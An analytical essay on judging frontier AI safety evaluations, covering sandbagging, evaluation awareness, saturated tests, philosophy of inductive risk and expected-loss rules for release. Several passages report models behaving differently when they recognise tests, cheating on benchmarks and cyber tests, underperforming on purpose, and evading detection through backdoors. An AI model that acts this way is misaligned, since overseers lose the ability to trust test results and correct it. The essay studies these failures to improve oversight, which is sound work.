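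The trial is better evidence about novices than any quiz, because it measures what people did at the bench. It suggests that a shortage of answers wasn't their main obstacle. But so few people in either group finished that the trial probably couldn't have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also dated from mid-2025. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that high scores on knowledge tests mean large uplift for novices, but it is weak evidence that a model from late 2026 gives them none.

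### Whether the model behaves the same way in use

Recent system cards report how often evaluation awareness seems to influence what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which a model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the newest of the four.

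These measurements come from tools that read a model's internal activity, so they can include cases where the model never mentions a test. In one simulated conversation spanning many months, an early version of Mythos 5.1 gave what Anthropic judged to be good support to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The internal readouts repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody in it had mentioned grading.

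Reviewers can't correct a test result just by knowing how often the model recognises that it is being tested. They also need to know how much that recognition changes its behaviour and in which direction, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either. The direction can vary. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on AI and judgement, OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert misbehaviour, which would make test results look too good. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini didn't reliably behave better in scenarios it recognised as artificial. It acted unethically more often when it took a scenario for a puzzle or a contest, which would make test results look too bad.

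One small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two models in a situation that tempted them to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs, and in 53% after reading that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. If a test had the same effect on Fable 5.2 as that notice, testers would underestimate how often it takes the shortcut in use by a factor of about five. The result is tentative because it comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work.

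A model's awareness that it is being tested also affects how to read clean results from government testers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no instances of sabotage. When prompted, two of the models could tell the test scenarios from deployment. The same two often refused to do safety-related research, and a refused task gives no evidence about how a model would behave on work it accepts.

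Models can also score too high for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained its answers, so its success on those questions didn't measure search skill. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports similar conduct in cybersecurity tests. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some. Testers who look only at final scores may overestimate a model's hacking skill and overlook a worrying tendency to cheat.

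### What sandbagging does to a null result

In a hypothetical example, a test detects a dangerous ability in 90% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of models that lack it. A reviewer starts with a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and the test finds nothing. A model with the ability would get this result 10% of the time, and a model without it 95% of the time. The odds that the model has the ability therefore fall from 1:4 to 1:38, a probability of about 2.6%.

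Suppose that a capable model would sandbag half the time, and that sandbagging always works. The test then misses 55% of capable models, and the same null result lowers the odds that the model is capable only to about 1 to 7 (12.6%). Okafor, whose loss ratio was 20, would release the model in the first case and hold it back in the second, even though the test results are identical.

Reviewers who can't estimate the rate of sandbagging can ask how high it would have to be to change their decision. Here Okafor would release the model only if a capable model would sandbag less than 10% of the time.

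The evidence on real models is incomplete. The AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS. That finding doesn't show how often models would do so unprompted. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites more recent results in which models performed worse on evaluations that seemed to be about safety than on ones that seemed to be about capabilities.

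Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1's tests of dangerous capabilities, 500 in biology and 300 in cybersecurity. A grader model scored each transcript for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. How much this should reassure a reviewer depends on how well the grader detects sandbagging in transcripts known to contain it.

Repeating the test wouldn't help if the same models hid the ability every time, but training them on similar tasks first might. If that training made four in five sandbagging models perform as well as the others, the test would catch 81% of capable models, and a null result would lower the probability that the model has the ability to 4.8%. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work where people can supply examples, such as known software flaws. They expect it to fail for abilities beyond human level, because nobody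 has examples to train on.

Grey and Segerie describe control evaluations, which test whether safeguards still work when a model actively tries to get round them. If the safeguards hold, the developer doesn't need to assume that the model means well, but does need to assume that the model tried as hard and as skilfully in the test as it could in use, so elicitation still matters.

### Later versions and new tools

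Developers often count on seeing warning signs before a dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart object that this assumes that milder "precursor" abilities exist, that testers can measure them, and that they appear early enough. The warning could come too late if a model improved quickly between tests, or not at all if one advance produced the precursor and the dangerous ability together.

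Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. On the company's index of general capability, which combines many benchmark scores, its best models followed a steady trend until Claude Mythos Preview jumped above it in April 2026. Later models have improved from that higher level at about the old pace. A forecast from the trend would therefore have worked for most releases but failed for Mythos Preview, which made the largest jump. The index also covers only general capability, and a particular dangerous skill could improve faster or slower.

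Checks can also go out of date. Anthropic had used older, weaker models to look for loopholes in the simulated computer environments it uses for training. While training Mythos 5.1, it found that some environments were rewarding the model for exploiting loopholes that the earlier checks had missed. In a full review, Anthropic found that about half of the computer-use environments encouraged cheating or left room for it, and it removed them from future training until it could improve them. The original checks may have been accurate about what the older models could find.

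The deployed product is also not always the model that testers examined. When Fable 5.1's safeguards block a request, an older model may take over the conversation. Anthropic therefore ran a smaller audit with the safeguards switched on, and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures because the older models were less well aligned. The older models were also less capable of giving dangerous help, so the overall effect on risk depends on which harm a reviewer is assessing.

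### When every model passes

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it. If nearly all models both above and below a danger threshold pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass is close to 1, so a pass is weak evidence of which side of the threshold a model is on.

The virology test is close to this point for Anthropic's strongest models. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored between 55% and 59%, all far above the expert average. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on an older version of the test software, but trailed it by 55% to 59% on the new version. The scores are still a reason to apply safeguards against known weapons, but they can't show whether one of these models has gained the much rarer skill needed to design new ones.

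Saturation can also leave a worrying result unresolved. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets.

Evaluators can instead watch people work with the model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams are too few for a precise estimate, and defending crops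 is only a stand-in for making weapons. Still, the exercise was a more direct test than a quiz of whether a model can replace scarce expertise.

Anthropic also relied on expert judgement. Its red teamers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak plans until someone challenged it, and made mistakes that only a specialist would notice. The company gave these weaknesses as its main reason for placing the model below its threshold for new biological weapons. Expert judgement can capture qualities that are hard to score automatically, but it depends on a few people and how well they used the model.

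Recent models have passed the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model every day, and concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. It also used a newer test, in which models diagnose engineering problems that its staff had already solved. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on this test, although staff found it somewhat more useful. Anthropic suspects that the test was at fault, partly because Mythos 5.1 tended to stop investigating sooner.

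Outside reviewers can check such judgements but may rely on the same sources. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1's research skills primarily on scores from 212 benchmarks and other information from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and what it already knew about earlier models. It also had ten business days of access to run a few tests itself. The model outperformed public models overall but remained below expert level on the tasks that needed most judgement, which matched the impressions of the researcher METR had interviewed. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's tests add some independent support, but both its assessment and Anthropic's draw on the staff's impressions, so a reader shouldn't count those impressions twice.

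When Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them than working without AI, the average answer was about four times. The company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR suspects that the staff's figures were too high. Even accurate figures wouldn't show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Researchers who write code four times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

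## Whether the stakes should change belief or only action

Suppose that an evaluator tests a model's hacking skill, allows for weak elicitation and sandbagging, and concludes that there is a 12% chance that a novice could use the model to break into a typical company network. The evaluator could report that figure, or could report that the model is not safe enough to release. The second conclusion depends on the evidence about the model and also on a judgment of how bad a break-in would be and what the developer would lose by waiting. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether people who assess evidence should deliver such verdicts, and whether they can avoid doing so.

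### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't avoid it:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
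5. So scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

Rudner pointed out that we would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how low the Manhattan Project's scientists had required the probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction to be before they set off the first atomic explosion, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

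The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." On Rudner's view, an evaluator who accepts that a model is safe has already taken a position on this risk and should state that position openly.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgements, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should supply probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey imagined testing a sample from a batch of polio vaccine. The hypothesis that the batch contains no active virus is the same whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, but a probability high enough to justify inoculating the monkeys might be too low for the children. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for everyone, either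 the doctor or the vet may get the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard would be too strict for the vet.

Developers face the same difficulty when they could use a model in several ways. If there is a 12% chance that the model is unsafe, the odds that it is safe are about 7 to 1. At the loss ratios that Ruiz and Okafor used, those odds are good enough for a monitored staff trial, but not for a general release or for publishing the weights. The 12% estimate is therefore useful for all three decisions, whereas a verdict of "not safe enough" would be wrong for the trial.

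Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 12% is accepting the hypothesis that it is 12%, and so is still making a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for the view that scientists should only supply probabilities, and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

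Part of the answer is that people don't usually decide how confident to feel, but they do decide what to publish. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. An evaluator whose private estimate is vague, perhaps anywhere from 5% to 25%, must choose whether to publish the middle of the range, the top or the whole range. The choice could affect who gets hurt if the estimate is wrong. Still, publishing the range leaves much more of the decision to other people than publishing the verdict "not safe enough" does. Rudner's rejoinder gives good reason to doubt that any report can be free of value judgements, but it does little to justify replacing probabilities with verdicts.

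### Value judgements inside the test

A more serious problem for Jeffrey is that evaluators make consequential choices before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, illustrates this with research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years, then looked for tumours. Pathologists classified the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and got different results each time. In 1990, seven experts using a new classification system still disagreed, so they decided by majority vote.

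A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will tend to underestimate the danger, and regulators may then leave the public exposed, while treating every one as cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. The 1990 review, which the paper industry had requested, led Maine to relax its rules. Hiding the doses from pathologists normally helps stop them from seeing what they want to see, but here they could have recognized the higher doses from the liver damage visible on the slides.

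Douglas finds similar choices at other stages of the research. A stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Interpreting the results also required assumptions about the effects of doses too low for the study to reveal much about them. With only 50 female rats at each dose, the study couldn't have detected a cancer that affected one extra rat in a hundred. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

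Someone grading a model's answers has the same problem as the pathologists. Suppose a model answers 200 dangerous questions, and 6 of the answers are clearly harmful and 14 are borderline. The failure rate is 3% if the grader passes the borderline answers and 10% if the grader fails them. If safe models usually fail about 3% of the time and unsafe ones about 10%, the grader's choice largely determines which kind of model this one appears to be. A board that sees only the final probability can't correct for that choice.

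Douglas gives values a limited role in such choices. The consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence to demand or which way to lean in a doubtful case, but they aren't evidence. For example, a model isn't safer because delaying it would be expensive. Values also matter little when there is almost no chance of error, or when an error would have no effect outside the research.

A defender of Jeffrey could tell the evaluator to report both failure rates and let the board decide. That works for a few important choices, but an evaluation may involve hundreds, and nobody writes most of them down. Douglas also objects that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their errors. On this view, the evaluator could still report "12% likely", but should also explain how the graders handled doubtful cases and which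 mistakes they tried hardest to avoid.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, quoted in Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, distinguished two attitudes that Rudner's argument treats as one. He defined believing a claim as being disposed to feel that it is true when you think about it, and accepting a claim as having a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not you feel that it is true. Cohen held that belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. Alston's example of acceptance without belief is an American football captain who arranges the defence for the play that seems most likely, without being at all sure that the other team will choose it.

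Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bratman's example of someone about to climb a ladder. They may already believe the ladder is stable, but because so much depends on it, they don't accept that it is until they have checked.

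Anthropic assumed, without being sure, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone make a known biological weapon. In Cohen's terms, the company accepted the claim without firmly believing it. A company can likewise accept that a model is safe for a staff trial but not for a general release, while its estimate of the danger stays at 12%. These decisions are consistent because they are policies for different situations.

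The evaluator could therefore report both that the chance of danger is 12% and that the company should treat the model as unsafe when deciding on general release. But the evaluator needs to label the first as an estimate and the second as a policy. Otherwise, someone may later mistake a cautious assumption for a finding and use it as the starting point for estimating the next model's abilities.

Belief and acceptance are harder to separate than Cohen thought. Alston regards a tendency to use a claim as a premise as part of believing it, and sees no point in separately accepting something you already firmly believe. This matters little when the evidence leaves a 12% chance of danger, because nobody should then be firmly convinced that the system is safe or that it is dangerous.

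### Whether the stakes affect what people know

Some philosophers defend pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether you know something, and not only how you should act, can depend partly on what would happen if you were wrong. In an example from Lloyd's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026), you make two nearly identical sandwiches, one with peanut butter and one with a nut-free spread, and note that the nut-free one is on the right. Ordinarily, people would say that you know which is which. Then you learn that a guest has a severe peanut allergy. A defender of pragmatic encroachment may say that you no longer know, even though your evidence hasn't changed.

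Jason Stanley defended a view of this kind in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, set out an argument for it:

1. If you know something, your grounds for it are good enough for you to rely on it.
2. Grounds that fall short of certainty but can still amount to knowledge may be good enough to rely on when the stakes are low and not when they are high.
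3. So whether you know something can vary with the stakes.

Fantl and McGrath find the first premise attractive and the conclusion counterintuitive. They would gladly give up the conclusion if they could defend the view that knowledge requires certainty. They claim only that higher stakes sometimes make knowledge harder to get.

The main objection comes from evidentialists, who think that what you should believe depends only on your evidence. As Lloyd explains, they would say you still know which sandwich is nut-free, and the guest's allergy changes only what you should do. Fantl and McGrath admit that their view has some strange consequences. For example, someone who doesn't know whether a bank is open on Saturday could come to know it by hearing that they won't need the money until the following Thursday.

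They reply that other theories have odd results too. You might lose your knowledge that a politician is honest when incriminating emails appear, and regain it when the emails turn out to be forgeries, which can also feel too quick. But the comparison is imperfect, because exposing a forgery removes a reason to think the politician dishonest, while postponing a deadline has no bearing on the bank's opening hours. McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines another response, on which you still know that the bank is open but the high stakes defeat your reason to act on it.

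Experiments on whether stakes affect how people use the word "know" have given mixed results. *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose, Machery and colleagues) found no effect of stakes on ordinary judgements about knowledge in any of the cultures studied. Shurakov (2025) found that raising the stakes made more people take back a claim that someone knew something. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) traces much of the disagreement in earlier work to the questions researchers asked. Stakes rarely affected answers when the evidence was fixed, but consistently did when participants had to say how much evidence someone should seek. Even an evidentialist can accept this last result as a guide to testing, because when to stop collecting evidence is a practical decision.

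Pragmatic encroachment, the view that the stakes can affect whether someone knows something, would make little difference to the evaluator's figure. Fantl and McGrath hold the strength of the grounds fixed, so 12% would remain 12% for both the staff trial and the general release. Their view matters more for claims such as "we know that the model can't do this". If the chance of danger is 2%, an evaluator might be entitled to say this before a staff trial but not before publishing the weights. A report can avoid the problem by giving the probability and leaving out the word "know".

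*Deliberation and pragmatic belief* considers "stake-sensitive" belief, whose strength varies with what is at stake. Given the same evidence, an evaluator who worked this way might assign the same claim a probability of 12% for a staff trial and 25% for a general release. Readers would have no stable figure to update when new test results arrived.

### Confidence under a standard of proof

In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) define "confidence" as the degree to which the evidence warrants a particular decision, such as deploying a model, under a stated standard, rather than as the probability that the model is dangerous. They would go ahead with decision D on evidence E only if this confidence, written Conf(D | E), exceeds a threshold τ(D). The organisation must set the threshold in advance, and it is higher when human safety is at risk. If confidence falls short, the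 organisation can collect more evidence, postpone the decision or add other controls.

They compare this to "guilty beyond reasonable doubt", which they interpret as a claim that the evidence meets a required standard rather than as a probability that the defendant did it. Jurors can acquit someone they think is probably guilty, and evaluators can likewise decline to approve a model they think is probably safe. "Not safe enough" is therefore ambiguous, and readers need to know whether the tests found a danger or were too few to justify the release. The analogy is imperfect because a criminal court reaches one verdict on each charge, while a developer may need different answers for staff, vetted researchers and the public.

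Srivastava and Sah are right that a single probability can hide how much evidence supports it. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it in a randomised rollout, records when doctors override it and checks whether its reliability changes. The other has only the accuracy figure, so it is less able to defend its decision to use the model. Similarly, one evaluator might estimate 12% after three months of testing, and another might guess 12% before running any tests. A company relying on the guess has more to gain from waiting for another test, because the result could easily change the estimate.

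But their definition uses the standard twice, once to judge whether the evidence warrants the decision and again to set the threshold. If a report gives a confidence of 0.7, a reader can't tell whether the evidence is weak or the standard is demanding. They also say that confidence is not a probability about the world, yet they allow organisations to represent it with a Bayesian posterior. They describe their score as a concept rather than a method of measurement. An evaluator could keep the useful parts of the proposal by separately reporting the 12%, the amount of testing behind it and the standard for each decision.

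### Words that mix the estimate with the standard

Many reports describe risk in words instead of numbers, such as the "very low" and "low" in Anthropic's risk reports. "Low" can describe a probability, or it can mean low enough for the planned use. One company might call a 12% chance of danger "low" because only a few closely watched staff will use the model, while another might call a 1% chance "high" because it plans to publish the weights. A reader who compared the two ratings would wrongly conclude that the second model was more likely to be dangerous. And if a company changes its rating from "low" to "very low", readers can't tell whether it has learned something about the model or relaxed its standard.

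"Ruled out" has the same problem. If the chance of danger is 2%, an evaluator who requires 95% confidence can say the tests have ruled it out, while one who requires 99% must say they haven't. So when several companies said in 2025 that they couldn't rule out a biological-weapons risk, that statement alone was compatible with a chance of 2% or 40%.

Defining words like "low" numerically helps, but doesn't remove every judgement. If "low" means below 10% and an evaluator's estimate runs from 7% to 14%, deciding whether to call it "low" still involves judging which mistake would be worse. Publishing the range alongside the word lets readers see how close the choice was.

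Keeping the estimate separate from the verdict also prevents people from counting the stakes twice. Suppose the evidence supports a 4% chance that a model is unsafe, but the evaluator reports 10% to be cautious. Okafor, whose loss ratio of 20 already accounts for the harm of a bad release, would approve the model at 4% but holds it back at 10%. If the evaluator always inflated the odds of danger by the same factor, Okafor would in effect be using a loss ratio of about 53, which nobody chose or defended.

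A good argument against reporting only the estimate is that the people who receive it may profit from a release, and a bare "12% likely" leaves them free to decide afterwards that 12% is acceptable. Srivastava and Sah's requirement to set the threshold in advance addresses this. The evaluator could then report that the chance of danger is 12%, that the company had agreed to accept at most 5% for a general release, and that the model therefore doesn't meet that standard. A reader who thinks 5% is too strict or too lenient can reject the verdict and still use the estimate.

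## How much confidence each decision needs

A company that accepts at most a 5% chance of danger for a general release needs a basis for that figure. It can work out the figure by comparing how bad it would be to release an unsafe model with how bad it would be to hold back a safe one.

### The expected-loss rule

Let P(unsafe) be the probability that a model is unsafe and P(safe) the probability that it is safe. Write C_unsafe for the cost of releasing an unsafe model and C_delay for the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected loss of P(unsafe) × C_unsafe, and holding it back has an expected loss of P(safe) × C_delay. The developer should go ahead when

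P(unsafe) × C_unsafe ≤ P(safe) × C_delay

Dividing both sides by P(safe) × C_unsafe gives

P(unsafe) / P(safe) ≤ C_delay / C_unsafe

The left side is the odds that the model is unsafe, and the right side is 1/L, where L is the loss ratio, C_unsafe / C_delay. A loss ratio of 19 allows odds of at most 1 to 19, which is a probability of 5%. So a company with a 5% limit in effect treats an unsafe release as 19 times as bad as a needless delay.

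The same inequality determines how much evidence the developer needs. Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the evidence must reduce the odds of danger by a factor of at least L times the prior odds. If L times the prior odds is 1 or less, the developer can go ahead without new evidence.

The table applies this to a model with a 10% prior chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 9. In every row, "unsafe" means the model can help a novice break into a typical company network, so only the losses differ. The loss ratios are illustrative. The last two columns give the number of clean prompts needed to supply the evidence, assuming, as Kaur does, that safe models fail half as often as unsafe ones.

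| Decision | Loss ratio | Highest acceptable chance of "unsafe" | Factor by which evidence must cut the odds | Clean prompts if unsafe models fail on 1% | Clean prompts if they fail on 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained internal use | 10 | 9% | 1.1 | 21 | about 2,100 |
| Vetted users | 100 | 1% | 11 | 478 | about 48,000 |
| General release | 1,000 | 0.1% | 111 | 936 | about 94,000 |
| Open weights | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1,111 | 1,393 | about 140,000 |

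Kaur does a similar calculation for a regulator who starts from even odds and uses a loss ratio of 100. The regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure if unsafe models fail on 1% of prompts, but about 92,000 if they fail on 0.01%.

Higher stakes require relatively few additional prompts. Each tenfold increase in the loss ratio adds fewer than 460 at the 1% rate, because the evidence from independent prompts multiplies.

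But these counts assume that every unsafe model would eventually fail. If 1% of unsafe models would always pass, for example because of a backdoor, a clean benchmark result can't cut the odds that a model is unsafe by more than a factor of 100, which is enough for vetted users but not for general release. For open weights, that share would have to be below 0.09%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,300 control models and catching all of them, whereas Anthropic's sabotage audit used three. A developer that wants to release a model widely will therefore usually have to reduce the harm an unsafe model could do, as well as test whether the model is unsafe.

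### What changes the loss ratio

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average harm from a success. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they put the additional harm at $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use it through an API. Safety filters would reduce this to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted users would reduce it to $0.32 billion. Publishing the weights would double the $67.9 billion to $135.8 billion.

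These figures are illustrative, since the researchers chose the effects of access without measuring them and scaled everything to an estimate of global cybercrime damage that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They assume, for example, that vetting leaves 0.1% of the exposure to low-skilled attackers but 9% of the exposure to state-level ones, who can use front companies or compromised accounts.

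Limiting access also reduces the benefits at stake. On these figures, moving from a public API to vetted users cuts the harm about 200-fold. If vetted users would get a tenth of the benefits of public access, withholding the model from them forgoes a tenth as much benefit, so the loss ratio falls only about 20-fold.

Safeguards reduce expected loss only to the extent that they work against real attackers, and reviewers should count that reduction only once. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attacks. If "unsafe" means that the model has a dangerous ability, the filter lowers the harm from releasing an unsafe model. If "unsafe" means that the model would do harm even with the filter on, the filter instead lowers the probability that the model is unsafe. A reviewer who adjusts both the harm and the probability could credit the filter with a hundredfold reduction in expected loss when it provides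 a tenfold one.

Reversibility affects the loss ratio because it limits how long the harm lasts. Suppose an unsafe model causes $10 million of harm a day. If the developer notices and withdraws it after ten days, the loss is $100 million. If the developer has published the weights, the harm might continue for three years and reach about $11 billion. Being able to withdraw a model helps little if nobody is monitoring it, or if the harm is a single event such as the release of a pathogen.

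A developer that considers only releasing a model or holding it back can also miss a better option. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is unsafe. Publishing the weights of an unsafe model would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and never publishing those of a safe one would cause a loss of 40. The loss ratio is 25 and the odds of safety are 49 to 1, so the rule favours publishing, with an expected loss of 20 against 39. But the developer could first run the model as a monitored service for three months. Suppose the delay causes a loss of 1 unit, an unsafe model would do 50 units of harm in that time, and monitoring would expose nine in ten unsafe models without raising false alarms. If the developer then publishes only when monitoring has found no problem, the expected loss is about 4. Monitoring has to come first because the developer cannot take back weights once it has published them.

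Waiting to deploy a model also has drawbacks, some of which concern safety. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them. Anterola and colleagues leave this benefit out of their main estimate of harm. When they assume that it offsets 75% of the harm from phishing and other common attacks, their estimate for the public API falls from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

Delay can also reduce risk if the time is used for safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, going at full speed leads to a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Doing safety research first, then developing the models with the help of growing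 computing power, lowers that chance to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These numbers depend on how much protection safety research produces, which Gan notes nobody has measured.

### When another test is worth running

A developer that is unsure about a model can often pay for another test. The value of that test is how much it would reduce the expected loss if the developer made the best use of the result. This is how *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the idea back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments.

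The decision about vetted users has a loss ratio of 100, so if a needless delay is a loss of 1 unit, releasing an unsafe model is a loss of 100. For the model with a 10% chance of being unsafe, release has an expected loss of 10 and holding back has an expected loss of 0.9, so the developer holds it back. Suppose a red team then offers a test that flags 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. A clean result would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 9.5, to about 1 to 86, but the developer needs odds of 1 to 100 to release it. The developer would hold the model back whatever the test found, so the test has no value for this decision.

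A slightly better test flags 95% of unsafe models and still flags 5% of safe ones. A clean result lowers the odds that the model is unsafe to 1 to 171, so the developer releases it. The expected loss is 0.5 from unsafe models that pass plus 0.045 from safe models that the test flags. The total is 0.545 instead of 0.9, which saves 0.355 units. If a needless delay costs $100 million, the developer should be willing to spend about $35 million on the test, including the cost of the time it takes.

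The weaker test is still useful for contained internal use, where the loss ratio is 10 and the test would save 0.76 units. Two independent runs could even support access for vetted users, because two clean results would divide the odds by 90. A developer should therefore judge a programme of tests as a whole, because judging each test alone could lead it to reject them all as too weak.

A test may not be worth running even when uncertainty is great. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) shows this for AI agents whose plans have gone wrong. Finding out how badly a plan has failed is useful only if, by the agent's estimate, the failure could be either more or less severe than the level at which the agent should change course.

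The organisation also has to be able to act on what it learns. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examined a firm's evaluation programme in which findings arrived every fortnight but the firm changed its production system only three times. This suggests that the firm had enough information but too little capacity to make repairs, although it may have bundled many repairs into each change.

### Priors that nobody can justify

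The table assumes a 10% prior, but there is no record of thousands of similar models to base that number on. Lowering the prior to 1% reduces the evidence needed for general release from a factor of 111 to about 10, and raising it to 50% increases the factor to 1,000. A developer could easily pick the prior that gives the answer it wants.

Reviewers can limit this problem by working backwards. If their evidence cuts the odds 50-fold and the loss ratio is 1,000, release requires prior odds of at most 1 to 20, or a probability of about 4.8%. They then need to agree only on whether the prior is above or below that threshold, not on its exact value.

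If they can't agree even on that, they can use imprecise probabilities, which means working with a range of priors instead of one. Suppose they consider any prior from 2% to 30% defensible. For general release, the evidence must then cut the odds by a factor of between 20 and 429, depending on the prior. A factor of 500 is enough for every prior in the range, a factor of 100 for only some, and a factor of 10 for none. When it is enough for only some, the reviewers need a further rule, such as holding the model back unless every prior in the range supports release. Using a range shows how uncertain the reviewers are, but the decision now depends on the ends of the range, which are also hard to justify. Under a rule like the one above, a wide enough range would block almost any release.

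Gan's model shows how demanding such a worst-case rule can be. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, and it must keep both promises at every level of safety-research productivity it can't rule out. In the scenario, no policy can meet both limits if productivity is below 57% of the value Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements, so a regulator that can't rule out a lower figure has to loosen one of them.

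Planners dealing with climate and disaster risk often use robust decision making, which tests each option against many possible futures and several measures of success. It doesn't require a probability for each future, but someone still has to choose which futures to test. Ziosi and colleagues say its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

### Losses that swamp the sum

Suppose a reviewer thinks an unsafe model could end civilisation, and counts this as a billion times worse than a needless delay. The reviewer should then approve release only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below about one in a billion. No test could show that, so the reviewer would reject a carefully tested model as well as a barely tested one. If the reviewer counts the loss as infinite, no finite amount of evidence would be enough to justify release.

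Holding back may also carry a small chance of catastrophe, for example if a less careful rival takes the lead. If the possible losses on both sides are infinite, the rule gives no answer, and if they are enormous but finite, the answer depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. This is a good reason to distrust the rule for the most extreme outcomes, but it favors neither holding back nor going ahead.

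A precautionary rule avoids the multiplication. Under such a rule, a developer takes protective measures whenever a serious harm is plausible and nobody has ruled it out. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out a biological-weapons risk were in effect following this rule. The burden on them was fairly small, because they could still release their models.

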